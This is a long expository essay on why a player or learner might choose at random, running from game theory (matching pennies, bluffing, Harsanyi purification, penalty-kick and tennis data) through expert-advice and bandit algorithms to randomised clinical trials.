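Suppose Ann thinks there is a probability *w* that Bob is still showing heads 60 per cent of the time, and that otherwise he has switched to always showing tails. Always showing heads then beats tossing a coin only if 0.2*w* is more than 1 − *w*, so she has to be more than five-sixths sure that he hasn't switched. Showing heads 60 per cent of the time doesn't improve these odds, because she gains an average of only 0.04 a round if he hasn't switched and loses 0.2 if he has, which is the same ratio of one to five. The advantage of leaning only slightly towards heads is that Bob will take longer to notice.

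That kind of confidence is hard to get. If Bob plays heads in 60 of 100 rounds, Ann has decent but not overwhelming evidence that he is biased at all, because a fair coin lands heads at least that often about 3 per cent of the time. Bob has also had those 100 rounds to study her.

Zollman describes a poker player in this position. Annie Duke was facing Erik Seidel, who knew her game well and adapted faster than she did whenever she changed her play. She stopped trying to outguess him, chose a strategy that minimised her maximum loss, and won. The reasoning is sound for anyone who learns more slowly than the opponent, though one match proves little. Zollman argues that such opponents also make sense of the assumption that someone will know your strategy in advance, which seems strange in a single game, because they can learn your strategy over a long career.

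### The Bayesian objection

In 1982 *Management Science* published a dispute over whether players need equilibrium theory. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, worked out what follows if players treat an opponent's move like any other uncertain fact. According to Levi's summary of their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), a player should maximise expected utility given her own probabilities for what the others will do, and no principle of Bayesian rationality fixes those probabilities. It is an empirical question whether an opponent is rational or thinks that the player is. Levi notes that rational players can therefore fail to reach a Nash equilibrium.

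On this view, if Ann thinks Bob will show heads with probability 0.6, she should show heads and needs no further theory. Icard makes the same point with rock-paper-scissors. If you think your opponent slightly favours rock and is equally likely to play paper or scissors, always playing paper is strictly better than any mixture. Kadane and Larkey concluded that some textbook distinctions, such as the one between zero-sum and other games, matter less than game theorists suppose, while the distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more.

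Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that the theory can help them form reasonable expectations even where they don't expect full rationality.

How useful that information is depends on the game. In the leader-and-follower table, the leader gets more from *a* than from *b* whatever the follower does, so when they move at the same time, a follower who knows she is rational can rule out *b*. In matching pennies, knowing that Bob is rational doesn't let Ann rule out either of his options. Heads is his best reply if he expects tails from her, and tails is his best reply if he expects heads, so he might rationally choose either. Ann therefore can't infer from Bob's rationality that he will show heads with probability one half. Even if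 she could, all her options would have the same expected value, so she would still have no reason to toss a coin. Kadane and Larkey have the better argument on the narrow question of whether the theory gives her a reason to mix.

### The mixture as other people's beliefs

Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out in 1995 what else the players would have to know. They also described a different reading of mixed strategies, which Zollman quotes: "players do not randomize; each player chooses some definite action". On this reading, a player's mixture describes what the others believe that player will do. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each pick a side, and each thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails.

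They proved that two players' beliefs must form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other believes. Matching pennies shows why. Suppose Ann believes that Bob will show heads with probability 0.6, and Bob knows this. He also knows that she is rational, so he is certain that she will show heads. Ann knows that he is certain of this and that he is rational, so she must be certain that he will show tails, which contradicts the 0.6. Any probability other than one half leads to a contradiction in the same way.

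This reading removes the puzzle, because nobody needs a reason to toss a coin. But it assumes you know exactly what your opponent believes, which is much more than knowing that he is rational. Zollman also observes that it changes the subject, since it no longer involves a player who is uncertain about her own action. Ann can't use it to decide what to play. If she shows heads in every round, Bob will soon stop believing that heads and tails are equally likely, so over repeated rounds something about her behaviour has to keep him unsure.

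### Bluffing by the cards

In poker, the hidden cards can supply the randomness. In the previous section's simplified game, the first player had to bluff with a third of her losing cards. Those cards were all alike, so she needed a die or something similar to decide when to bluff. Real cards differ, and Bellman and Blackwell (1949), in *Some two-person games involving bluffing*, used those differences to replace the die.

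Zollman gives a simplified version of their game. A bettor and a responder each put 1 into the pot and receive a card with a number between 0 and 1. The bettor's card is hidden and equally likely to be any number in that range, while the responder's is face up. The bettor can check or bet 2. If the bettor checks, the player with the higher card wins the pot. If the bettor bets, the responder can fold or match the bet and compare cards.

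Say the face-up card is 0.6. The bettor beats it with 40 per cent of her cards and should bet on all of those. She should also bluff with a third of the others, that is, with 20 per cent of all her cards. One bet in three is then a bluff. A responder who calls wins 3 a third of the time and loses 3 the rest, for an average loss of 1, which is also what he loses by folding. (If the face-up card is *y*, the right share of losing cards to bluff with is (1 − *y*)/2*y*, as long as *y* is at least ⅓. Below that she should always bet.)

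To bluff a third of the time, the bettor could roll a die whenever she holds a losing card. Or she could bet when her card is below 0.2, check between 0.2 and 0.6, and bet above 0.6. This second plan is deterministic because it fixes one action for each card, but the responder faces the same odds. Knowing the rule doesn't help him, because he can't see her card. In this version, the responder has no hidden card of his own, so he needs another way to call half the time.

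If both cards are hidden, neither player needs to randomize. Bellman and Blackwell (1950), in *On Games Involving Bluffing*, solved a game in which the first player either bets or gives up her stake of 1. When the bet is 2, she folds the lowest quarter of her cards and bets on the rest, and the second player calls with the top half of his. Her bets on cards between ¼ and ½ are bluffs, because those cards lose to every card he calls with. For a bet of size *a*, she folds below (*a*/(*a* + 2))² and he folds below *a*/(*a* + 2), so with a bet of 8 the thresholds are 0.64 and 0.8.

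Bellman and Blackwell wrote that they had discovered deterministic solutions "with considerable surprise", because experience of the game suggested that players had to mix. They also showed that in such card games, under mild assumptions, a deterministic strategy can come arbitrarily close to the expected payoff of any mixed one by using the randomness of the deal instead of a coin flip. They could not prove that an exact deterministic solution always exists.

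Poker writers have gone further and suggested basing decisions on things like an opponent's stack of chips or the time spent at the table. This gives weaker protection than using the card, which an opponent cannot see even if he knows the bluffing rule. He can see the chips, so once he works out the rule he can tell when the player is bluffing.

### Small private reasons

Matching pennies has no cards, but in 1973 Harsanyi found a substitute for them that works in nearly all games. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one game to the next, with a mood or a passing preference, and that only that player knows by how much. Game theorists call the result purification, because each player ends up with a pure strategy.

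In this version of matching pennies, Ann gets a bonus of ε*a* whenever she shows heads, and Bob gets a bonus of ε*b* whenever he does, where the constant ε sets the size of the bonuses. The numbers *a* and *b* are independent draws from the range −1 to 2, with all values equally likely, and each player sees only their own. Bob expects Ann to show heads with probability *q*, and Ann expects Bob to show heads with probability *p*.

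Heads earns Ann 2*p* − 1 + ε*a* on average, and tails earns her 1 − 2*p*, so she shows heads when

*a* > (2 − 4*p*)/ε.

Heads earns Bob 1 − 2*q* + ε*b*, and tails earns him 2*q* − 1, so he shows heads when

*b* > (4*q* − 2)/ε.

A draw from this range exceeds a cutoff *t* with probability (2 − *t*)/3. Putting in the two cutoffs gives

*q* = 2/3 − (2 − 4*p*)/(3ε) and *p* = 2/3 − (4*q* − 2)/(3ε),

and solving the pair gives

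*q* = 1/2 + ε(4 + 3ε)/(32 + 18ε²) and *p* = 1/2 − ε(4 − 3ε)/(32 + 18ε²).

With ε = 0.1, Ann shows heads 51.3 per cent of the time and Bob 48.9 per cent. With ε = 0.01 the figures are 50.13 and 49.88, and as ε shrinks towards zero both approach one half, the equilibrium mixture of the original game. (Zollman's 2020 draft works through the same example but takes the chance of falling below a cutoff where it needs the chance of exceeding it, so his formula is different.)

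The range is deliberately lopsided, with two draws in three positive, so each player would slightly prefer heads most of the time but shows heads only about half the time. If Ann followed that preference and showed heads two-thirds of the time, Bob would earn ⅔ more from tails than from heads before any bonus. With ε = 0.1, no bonus exceeds 0.2, so he would always show tails, and Ann would then want to show tails too. The only stable cutoffs are those at which both players show heads close to half the time.

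Each player in this game prefers one option, except in the very unlikely case that their draw lands exactly on the cutoff, and neither tosses a coin to decide. If ε = 0.1 and Ann draws *a* = 1, she expects to earn 0.054 more from heads than from tails, so she shows heads. Bob can't see her draw, so to him her choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

This is a good answer to Aumann's doubt as a description of how people might come to look random. As advice, it is a reason not to mix, as Zollman says, because a player can take her best action every time and still be unpredictable. It also depends on moods that are hidden and change from round to round. If Ann prefers heads all evening, Bob will eventually notice. To find the right cutoff, she must also already have a correct estimate of how often Bob shows heads, and Kadane and Larkey said no theory could give her that.

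### Frequencies in a population

A mixed strategy can also describe a population in which each individual always plays the same option, with the probabilities giving the fraction who play each one. John Nash suggested this reading in his 1950 doctoral thesis, and biologists use it widely. In a standard example, two animals compete for food worth 2. A "hawk" fights for it and a "dove" gives way. When two hawks fight, the winner gets 2 and the loser's injury counts as −8, so each gets −3 on average. A hawk that meets a dove gets all the food, and two doves get 1 each. If a fraction *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk gets 2 − 5*h* on average and a dove gets 1 − *h*. These are equal when a quarter of the animals are hawks.

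Each animal can be a hawk or a dove for life. If hawks rise to 30 per cent, they earn 0.5 against the doves' 0.7, so doves leave more offspring and the proportion of hawks falls back. Selection keeps the mixture stable, and no animal needs a reason to randomise. This doesn't happen in every game. With one population of matchers and another of mismatchers, the proportions in the usual model of selection circle around one half without settling there.

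In human groups, a rule can take the place of selection. Zollman's example is El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded. In many equilibria, certain people go and the rest stay home, but each of these requires a list of names. In the only equilibrium where everyone follows the same rule, each person decides by tossing a suitably biased coin. No single customer has a reason to prefer the coin to simply going, but someone choosing a rule for the whole town does, as the philosopher J. J. C. Smart saw in a similar case, because the coin rule is easy to announce and treats everyone alike.

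### Do people mix as the theory predicts?

Equilibrium theory predicts that every option a player uses will succeed equally often and that the sequence of choices will show no pattern. Researchers can check both predictions without knowing what the players are thinking. An opponent can exploit a pattern even when the player uses each option in the right proportion. Suppose Bob shows heads exactly half the time but switches sides after 60 per cent of rounds. If Ann always bets on a switch, she wins an average of 0.2 a round, as much as she could win if he showed heads 60 per cent of the time.

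Barry O'Neill ran the best-known laboratory test in 1987. Each player held an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both laid down a card at the same moment. The first player won if both cards were jokers or if they were two different non-jokers, and the second player won otherwise. At equilibrium, both players choose the joker 40 per cent of the time and each other card 20 per cent, and the first player wins 40 per cent of the rounds. O'Neill had 25 pairs of students play 105 rounds for 5 cents a round. First players chose the joker about 36 per cent of the time and second players about 43 per cent, and first players won about 41 per cent of the rounds.

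In 1990 James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reexamined the individual sequences and found that many players' choices depended on what had happened in earlier rounds, even though the averages had seemed to support the theory. Indifference may be one reason. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mixture, a player loses nothing by straying from it, so she has little incentive to correct herself until somebody exploits her.

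People mix better when they have an opponent. In most earlier experiments, researchers had asked participants to write down random sequences, and these contained too few long runs of the same choice. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu (1992) instead had people play a competitive game for money. Icard reports that the players' sequences passed fairly stringent tests of randomness. A few participants used simple deterministic strategies and did at least as well as a random player, some apparently because they had correctly guessed where their opponents would deviate from chance. Others who tried something similar did worse.

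Professional athletes have more practice and more at stake than people in laboratory experiments. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in ten major tennis matches, with 40 cases, one for each server on each side of the court. A server should win equally often when serving to the receiver's left and right. Walker and Wooders could reject this at the 5 per cent level in only one case, where two would be expected by chance. But the players switched direction too often for their serves to be random, as people in laboratories do.

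Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) examined 459 penalty kicks from the French and Italian leagues and found the results broadly consistent with equilibrium. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003) used 1,417 kicks, enough to estimate the game's payoffs and calculate its equilibrium. A kicker's natural side is the one he finds easier, which for a right-footed player is his left. The table gives the percentage of kicks that scored.

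| | Keeper dives to the natural side | Keeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to the natural side | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| Kicker shoots to the other side | 95.0 | 58.3 |

Given these rates, kickers should choose the natural side 61.5 per cent of the time, and they chose it 60.0 per cent. Keepers should dive to that side 58.0 per cent of the time, and they did so 57.7 per cent. Among players with at least 30 recorded penalties, Palacios-Huerta also found that success rates were mostly equal across sides and that one choice did not predict the next.

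The match is striking, but it doesn't show that kickers randomize in their heads. A kicker who chooses each time based on how his ankle feels, as in Harsanyi's model, would produce the same figures.

Such tests are also easy to pass when samples are small. Suppose a server wins about 65 per cent of points and serves 40 times to each side. Chance alone would typically separate the two win rates by about 11 percentage points, so a real difference of 5 or 10 points would usually go unnoticed. Kenneth Kovash and Levitt (2009) used much larger samples from American sport, with over three million baseball pitches and 125,000 football plays. They found that pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both alternated too much. They roughly estimated that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year.

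Laboratory studies of professionals have given conflicting results. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish footballers played O'Neill's game almost exactly as the theory predicts, while students did not. In 2010, Levitt, John List and David Reiley found that American footballers and professional poker and bridge players did not follow the theory's predictions either. Wooders reanalysed the Spanish data that year and found that the footballers had kept too close to the equilibrium frequencies. In the second half of the session, they played more of the cards they had underused in the first.

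The theory has held up better in tennis. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders (2023) repeated the Wimbledon test on nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Win rates for the two serve directions were very close to equal for men and somewhat less so for women. Higher-ranked players fit the theory more closely.

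## Does learning require random choices?

A tennis player randomises her serves because the receiver is trying to guess where they will go. Randomising can also help a weather forecaster, even though she has no opponent and her predictions don't affect the weather. In a standard machine learning problem, a forecaster who randomises can guarantee about half as many mistakes, on average, as one who doesn't.

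In the problem called prediction with expert advice, *n* experts each say "rain" or "dry" every day, the learner makes its own forecast, and then everyone sees the weather. The learner assumes nothing about the experts, who may be ignorant or copy one another, and nothing about the weather, which need not follow any probability distribution. It therefore can't guarantee that it will often be right, but it can try to do nearly as well as the best expert. Its regret is how many more mistakes it makes than the expert who made the fewest.

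### The weighted majority algorithm

Following the majority of the experts is a poor plan. *Learning from Experts* (Charikar 2013) points out that the majority could be wrong every day while one expert is always right. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (also the title of Yudkowsky's post) describes a method that gives more weight to experts with better records.

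1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Each day, add up the weights of the experts who say "rain" and of those who say "dry", and forecast whichever has the larger total.
3. When the day is over, halve the weight of every expert who was wrong.

If the best expert makes *m* mistakes, the learner makes at most 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*). Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, proves this by following the experts' total weight, which starts at *n*. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side, so halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. After *M* mistakes, the total is at most *n*(3/4)ᴹ. It is also at least (1/2)ᵐ, because that is the weight of the best expert alone. So (1/2)ᵐ ≤ *n*(3/4)ᴹ, and taking logarithms gives

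*M* ≤ (*m* + log₂ *n*)/log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*).

With 16 experts, the best of whom is wrong 10 times, the learner makes at most 33 mistakes. With 1,024 experts it makes at most 48, so having 64 times as many experts adds only 15 mistakes to the bound. The factor of 2.41 matters more. A commenter in *Seq Rerun The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, an online discussion, noted that if the better of two experts is wrong on 41 days out of 100, the bound allows about 101 mistakes, which is more than the number of days and so guarantees nothing.

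A gentler penalty than halving can bring the factor close to 2, but no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than 2*m* mistakes. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a short proof. One expert always says "rain" and another always says "dry". An adversary who knows the learner's program can predict each forecast and choose the opposite weather, so after *T* days the learner has made *T* mistakes. Exactly one of the two experts was wrong each day, so the better one made at most *T*/2 mistakes. The learner's regret is therefore at least *T*/2 for any deterministic rule.

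With more than two options, a deterministic learner can do even worse. Suppose it picks one of ten options every day, and each option has a loss of either 0 or 1. The adversary assigns a loss of 1 only to the option that the learner is about to pick. The learner loses 1 every day, while the best option has a loss of 1 on at most a tenth of the days. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states the general result that, with *K* options over *T* days, the learner's total loss is *T* even though the best option's total is at most *T*/*K*.

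### Drawing an expert at random

The randomised version of the algorithm picks one expert each day, with probability proportional to the expert's weight, and repeats that expert's forecast. If experts with three-quarters of the total weight say "rain", it forecasts rain with probability 3/4.

*Online Learning with Experts* (Sauerwald, 2022) compares the two versions over four days on which two experts disagree and the weather is always the opposite of what the weighted vote predicts.

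| Day | Weight of each expert | Mistakes by the vote | Expected mistakes by the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 and 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Total | | 4 | 7/3 |

Each expert is wrong twice. In this example, the weather proves the more heavily weighted expert wrong whenever the weights differ, so an adversary who knew the weights could have chosen it. Randomising "dilutes the worst case", in Blum's phrase, because an adversary who knows the weights still doesn't know which expert the learner will draw.

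The general proof follows the total weight again, but now the learner multiplies the weight of each wrong expert by 1 − ε instead of halving it. Let *F* be the fraction of the weight on the wrong side on a given day. This is also the learner's chance of making a mistake that day, so the sum of *F* over all days is its expected number of mistakes, E. Each day the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε*F*, which is at most exp(−ε*F*). By the end it is at most *n* exp(−εE). The best expert's weight is (1 − ε)ᵐ, so

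E ≤ (*m* ln(1/(1 − ε)) + ln *n*)/ε,

which is at most (1 + ε)*m* + (ln *n*)/ε when ε is no more than a half. Under the weighted vote, an adversary could cause a whole mistake by putting just over half of the weight on the wrong side. Under the draw, the same split causes only about half a mistake on average, while the total weight falls just as much.

Suppose there are 16 experts and the best one is wrong 100 times. The deterministic algorithm with halving guarantees at most 250 mistakes, and no deterministic method could guarantee fewer than 200. The randomised version with ε = 1/6 makes at most about 133 on average. It could make more in a single run, but if the data do not react to the learner's forecasts, the chance of more than 200 mistakes is below 2 in 100,000 by Littlestone and Warmuth's formula.

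The factor of two is close to the exact ratio between the best deterministic and the best randomised methods. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) presents a randomised rule whose expected number of mistakes is half of a nearly optimal deterministic bound from the 1990s, apart from negligible terms.

With ε set to √(ln *n*/*T*), the regret over *T* days is at most 2√(*T* ln *n*). For 16 experts, this bound is 333 extra mistakes over 10,000 days, about one a month, and 3,330 over a million days, about one a year. No method can guarantee slower growth than √(*T* ln *n*), but the average regret per day still falls towards zero. For a deterministic learner facing the adversary, the average can stay at half a mistake per day forever.

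The learner needs to choose at random only because it must answer yes or no. Suppose instead that it can state a probability of rain, and that its loss is the distance between that number and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). Littlestone and Warmuth prove that forecasting the weighted average of the experts' forecasts then gives the same bound as the randomised method. Even an adversary who knows the forecast will be ½ can cause a loss of only ½.

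This works for any convex loss, meaning one where the loss from an average forecast is never more than the average of the losses from the individual forecasts. With squared error, a forecast of ½ loses ¼ whether or not it rains, while tossing a coin to choose between forecasts of 0 and 1 loses ½ on average, so randomising is worse than averaging. Averaging isn't possible when the choice is between two actions, such as carrying an umbrella or leaving it at home.

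### Is the adversary a trick?

In November 2008, Yudkowsky used the algorithm to illustrate his suspicion of such results. He observed that the learner gains no information from the random draws, because it sees every expert's forecast and the correct answer whatever it predicts. The draws also lead it to make predictions that it rates as less likely to be correct. If 70 per cent of the cards in a shuffled deck are blue and the rest are red, always guessing blue is right 70 per cent of the time, while guessing at random, with blue 70 per cent of the time and red the rest, is right only 58 per cent of the time.

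His explanation was that the proof assumes the environment can anticipate everything except the random numbers. If the adversary also has those numbers, the improved bound no longer holds, even though the learner makes exactly the same forecasts. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, he therefore predicted that if some of the experts are better than chance, the deterministic version should make fewer mistakes on real problems, where the environment is not usually "an adversarial telepath".

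A simple case supports the prediction. Suppose three experts are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time, while following one expert at random is right only 70 per cent of the time. The worst case is also unlikely to come up by accident. Once the experts' forecasts are fixed, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of outcomes over 100 days makes a given deterministic learner wrong every day. Sauerwald tells his students that the point of the algorithm is its worst-case guarantee, and that other methods do much better when the experts' errors are random.

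Computer scientists who commented on the post replied that people want guarantees because they don't know what data to expect, not because they think an adversary can read their minds. Suppose a row of 1,000 boxes contains 250 coins, one to a box, all in the left half or all in the right half, and you have to find out which half. If you open boxes in a fixed order, you may have to open 251, because the coins could be in the boxes you open last. If you open boxes at random, you find a coin after four on average, wherever they are. Yudkowsky answered that people should then say openly that "worst case" means an adversary who can read everything except the random bits.

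Littlestone and Warmuth write that their bounds depend on adequate independence between the learner's draws and the data, and they state the condition formally. They also describe a way to randomise that shows why their result is consistent with the averaging argument. If the weather doesn't react to the forecasts, the learner can draw a single number *r* between 0 and 1 at the start, then forecast rain whenever the experts who say "rain" have at least a fraction *r* of the weight. This is a lottery over deterministic methods, one for each value of *r*. Given any probability distribution over the weather, some value of *r* does at least as well on average as the lottery. But for each value there are weather sequences on which the method is wrong every day, so no single value can match the lottery's guarantee.

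Yudkowsky is right about where the advantage comes from, and his prediction is reasonable for data that nobody has arranged. But adversaries are less far-fetched than he suggests. Spam filtering is a common application, and spammers do change their messages to get past filters. Data can also happen to be hard for an algorithm without anyone intending it. Quicksort, a method for sorting lists, repeatedly picks an item and splits the list around it. A version that always picks the first item is slowest on lists that are already in order, which are common. Picking the middle item fixes that case, but the programmer has to think of it first. Picking at random takes the same time on average for every list of distinct items of a given length.

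### Guessing which number is larger

*Deterministic Strategies Can Be Suboptimal*, a post on the same forum, describes a game that tests these ideas. An opponent who knows your method picks two different numbers. An arbiter tosses a fair coin to decide which one to show you, and you guess whether it is the larger. It seems impossible to be right more than half the time, because you know nothing about the other number.

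A deterministic player cannot guarantee being right more than half the time. Such a player gives a fixed answer, "larger" or "smaller", for each number they might see. Among any three numbers, two must get the same answer, and if the opponent picks those two, the player is right exactly half the time.

The post's solution is to choose a function P that always increases and stays between 0 and 1, and to say "larger" with probability P(*x*) when you see *x*. If the numbers are *a* and *b*, with *a* smaller, your chance of being right is

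½(1 − P(*a*)) + ½P(*b*) = ½ + ½(P(*b*) − P(*a*)),

which is more than a half for every possible pair. With P(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), you are right 73 per cent of the time if the numbers are −1 and 1, and 52 per cent if they are 3 and 5.

You can get the same odds by drawing a secret threshold at random and saying "larger" whenever the number you see is above it. If the threshold falls between the two numbers, you are certain to be right, and otherwise you have an even chance.

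Commenters on the post pointed out that the opponent can make your advantage as small as he likes by choosing two numbers very close together, or two very large ones. So although you beat 50 per cent against every pair, you can't guarantee any particular figure above it. If the opponent has to choose from 1, 2 and 3, you can guarantee 75 per cent by tossing a coin to set the threshold at 1.5 or 2.5. You are right that often if the numbers are neighbours, and always right if they are 1 and 3. With the whole numbers from 1 to 101, the best you can guarantee is 50.5 per cent.

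Yudkowsky's diagnosis also applies to this game. An opponent who learns the threshold can keep both numbers on the same side of it. A player who has a probability distribution over the pairs does best with the threshold most likely to fall between the two numbers. But a player who knows nothing about how the opponent chooses has no such distribution, and can be sure of beating an even chance only by randomising.

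### Exploring with a plan

A forecaster finds out how every expert did, but many learners see only the result of the option they chose. Icard's example is a diner who can order a dish she knows or try a new one. If she never experiments, she may miss a better dish. But experimenting doesn't in itself require chance.

Suppose the familiar dish is worth 0.6 to her every time. She thinks the new one has a 0.4 chance of being worth 1 every time, and is otherwise worth nothing. If this is her last visit, she should order the familiar dish. If she has ten visits left, she should try the new dish on the first and go back to the familiar one only if she dislikes it. That plan is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (9 × 0.6) = 7.24 on average, while always ordering the familiar dish is worth 6.

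In general, a learner can plan its experiments this way if it has a prior, meaning a probability distribution over what the options might be like. It can treat its current beliefs as its situation in a Markov decision process, and some deterministic policy is then optimal. The mathematician Richard Bellman took this approach to exploration in the 1950s.

In the 1970s, John Gittins found a simple form of the optimal plan for the standard "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. The learner picks one option per step, the options are independent, an option changes only when picked, and later rewards shrink by the discount factor γ at each step. An option's Gittins index is the fixed payment per step that would make the learner indifferent between taking that payment forever and being free to try the option first. The index depends only on that option's own record, and the optimal plan is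 always to pick the option with the highest index.

With γ = 0.9, a fixed payment of *g* per visit is worth 10*g* in total. Trying the new dish has a 0.4 probability of turning out well, which is worth 10. Otherwise, the diner gets nothing on that visit and takes the fixed payment from the next visit on, which is worth 9*g*. The two options are equally good when 10*g* = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9*g*, which gives *g* ≈ 0.87. So the new dish is worth trying first even if the familiar one is worth 0.86. The new dish's expected value on a single visit is only 0.4, and the rest of the 0.87 is the value of what she might learn by trying it.

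The rule fails if trying one option tells you about another, or if options change while you are not using them. The learner then has to plan for everything it might come to believe, and the possibilities multiply quickly. With ten dishes that can each please or disappoint, there are more than 10¹⁷ possible records of up to 50 visits. Icard notes that solving sequential decision problems exactly is intractable in general, so although an optimal deterministic plan exists, it may be of little use to a learner that can't compute it.

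### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a less demanding method for choosing between medical treatments. For each treatment, the learner draws a possible success rate at random, with each rate's chance of being drawn proportional to how plausible the learner considers it. The learner then uses the treatment with the highest draw and updates its beliefs from the result. The probability that it uses a treatment therefore equals the probability it assigns to that treatment being the best.

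Suppose treatment A has worked for 6 out of 10 patients and treatment B for 1 out of 2. A learner that began by considering every success rate equally likely would now estimate 58 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B. A doctor who always used the treatment with the better estimate might never try B again. Thompson sampling gives B to the next patient with probability 0.38, because two patients are too few to rule out that B is better. If A had worked for 60 out of 100 patients and B for 50 out of 100, that probability would be about 0.08. Thompson sampling therefore experiments less as evidence builds up, without needing to plan ahead.

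In a bandit problem with fixed success rates, Thompson sampling's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, which is the slowest growth any method can achieve in general. Some deterministic methods match this rate. One well-known family adds a margin to each option's estimated success rate, with larger margins for options that have had fewer trials, and picks the option with the highest total. Thompson sampling is popular because it is easy to run and works well, and its random draws also help when results arrive late. If a clinic comparing two treatments has to treat 100 patients before it learns how any of them did, a simple deterministic rule may give them all the same treatment, while Thompson sampling tries both.

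Thompson sampling isn't the best plan, however. Nothing learned from the last patient can help a later one, yet in the first example it would still choose B for that patient with probability 0.38. Thompson sampling is a good example of Icard's first reason for randomising, a lack of time to find the best plan.

### When the options work against the learner

Bandit problems require random choices if the rewards can follow any pattern. The adversary that assigned a loss to whichever of ten options the learner was about to pick also works against a deterministic bandit learner, which has even less information.

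Besides hiding the choice, randomness now helps the learner estimate losses it doesn't observe. The standard method, Exp3, keeps a weight for each option as in the randomised majority algorithm, but it receives only the loss of the option it picks. To compensate, it divides that loss by the probability of having picked that option, and counts the others as zero. If it picks an option one time in ten and the option's loss is 1, it records a loss of 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct value, 1. A deterministic learner can't make this correction, because the options it leaves out have no chance of being picked. Exp3's regret over *T* rounds with *K* options grows in proportion to √(*TK* ln *K*), so its average regret per round falls towards zero.

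*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives an example of how missing information can hurt a deterministic learner. Suppose a lender gets advice from many experts, the best of whom is wrong about at most 4 of 10,000 applicants. The lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. The applicants come in 50 blocks of 200. In each block, a different expert says to lend to everyone and all the others say to refuse, and every loan the lender makes goes bad.

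If the lender makes at least 4 loans in every block, it ends up with at least 200 bad loans. If it makes fewer than 4 in some block, it refuses at least 197 applicants in that block. An adversary who knows the lender's rule knows who they will be and can make them all people who would have repaid, so each refusal is a mistake. The expert who recommended lending to that block was then wrong at most 3 times. Either way, the lender makes about 200 mistakes. If it chooses at random which applicants to test with a loan, the adversary can't know in advance whom it will refuse, and the best randomised learners make fewer mistakes.

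### Randomised experiments

Medical researchers use chance in a similar way when they choose at random which patients get a new treatment. The statistician R. A. Fisher argued in 1935 that too many other causes might affect the result to list them all. If healthier patients get the treatment, for example, it will look better than it is. Random assignment prevents such differences from systematically favouring either group, and in a large trial the groups will be close to equal on average.

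A Bayesian can object that a researcher should choose whichever assignment she expects to teach her most. In Icard's example, a trial has four patients, and the researcher is certain that only one trait could affect the outcome and that two of the patients have it. She should put one patient with the trait in each group, which she can do in four ways. If she instead splits the four into pairs completely at random, there is a one in three chance that both patients with the trait end up in the same group. If they do, the trial can't distinguish the treatment's effect from the trait's.

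Drawing lots also doesn't guarantee balance on traits nobody knows about. If 10 of 20 patients have a hidden trait, a random split into two groups of 10 will put at least 7 of them in one group about 18 per cent of the time. The Bayesian adds that if she has no idea who has the trait, any assignment she makes without looking at the patients is as likely to be balanced as a random one.

That is correct if her choice is unrelated to the trait, but people often choose what is convenient. Bonassi, Nishimura and Stern, in *In Defense of Randomization*, model a researcher who has to collect data from one of two patients and picks one who can easily come to the clinic, if there is one. Someone else then uses the data to judge whether a hypothesis is true, gaining 1 if right and losing 2 if wrong. In their example, this decision-maker's expected gain is 0.175 if the researcher picks the patient and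 0.25 if a random draw does. Bonassi and colleagues acknowledge that the decision-maker would also expect 0.25 if he picked a patient himself. The draw helps by taking the choice away from someone with other aims. They suggest that a researcher working alone may also need this protection, since she can't be sure that convenience isn't influencing her.

The best argument for randomising applies when a researcher has to convince other people. Leonard Savage, who accepted the averaging argument, conceded that randomisation may be needed because "more than one person is ordinarily concerned with an investigation". Joseph Kadane and Teddy Seidenfeld (1990) distinguished experiments to learn, which a researcher runs for her own information, from experiments to prove, which she runs to convince someone else.

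Suppose a company gives its drug to 10 of 20 patients, and exactly those 10 recover. If the company chose the 10, a sceptic can say that it picked the people who were going to recover anyway, and can say this of any fixed assignment. If the company drew the 10 by lot, the sceptic has to believe that the draw happened to pick exactly the 10 who would have recovered anyway, which has a chance of 1 in 184,756. The sceptic has the same role as the adversary in the forecasting problem, and the draw works against both because neither can know its result in advance.

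Abhijit Banerjee and co-authors modelled this formally in 2017. Their experimenter cares how informative the trial is, judged partly by her own beliefs and partly by the least favourable beliefs in her audience. A fixed assignment is best if only her own beliefs count, but a random one is better if the audience's beliefs count at all and the sample is large enough.

This argument holds only if the audience can trust the draw. A researcher who keeps drawing lots in private until the healthier patients end up in the treatment group has chosen the assignment herself, and the sceptic's objection applies again. She can remove that objection by publishing the procedure before the trial and having an outsider make the draw.

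## Why can an agent with limited memory gain from chance?

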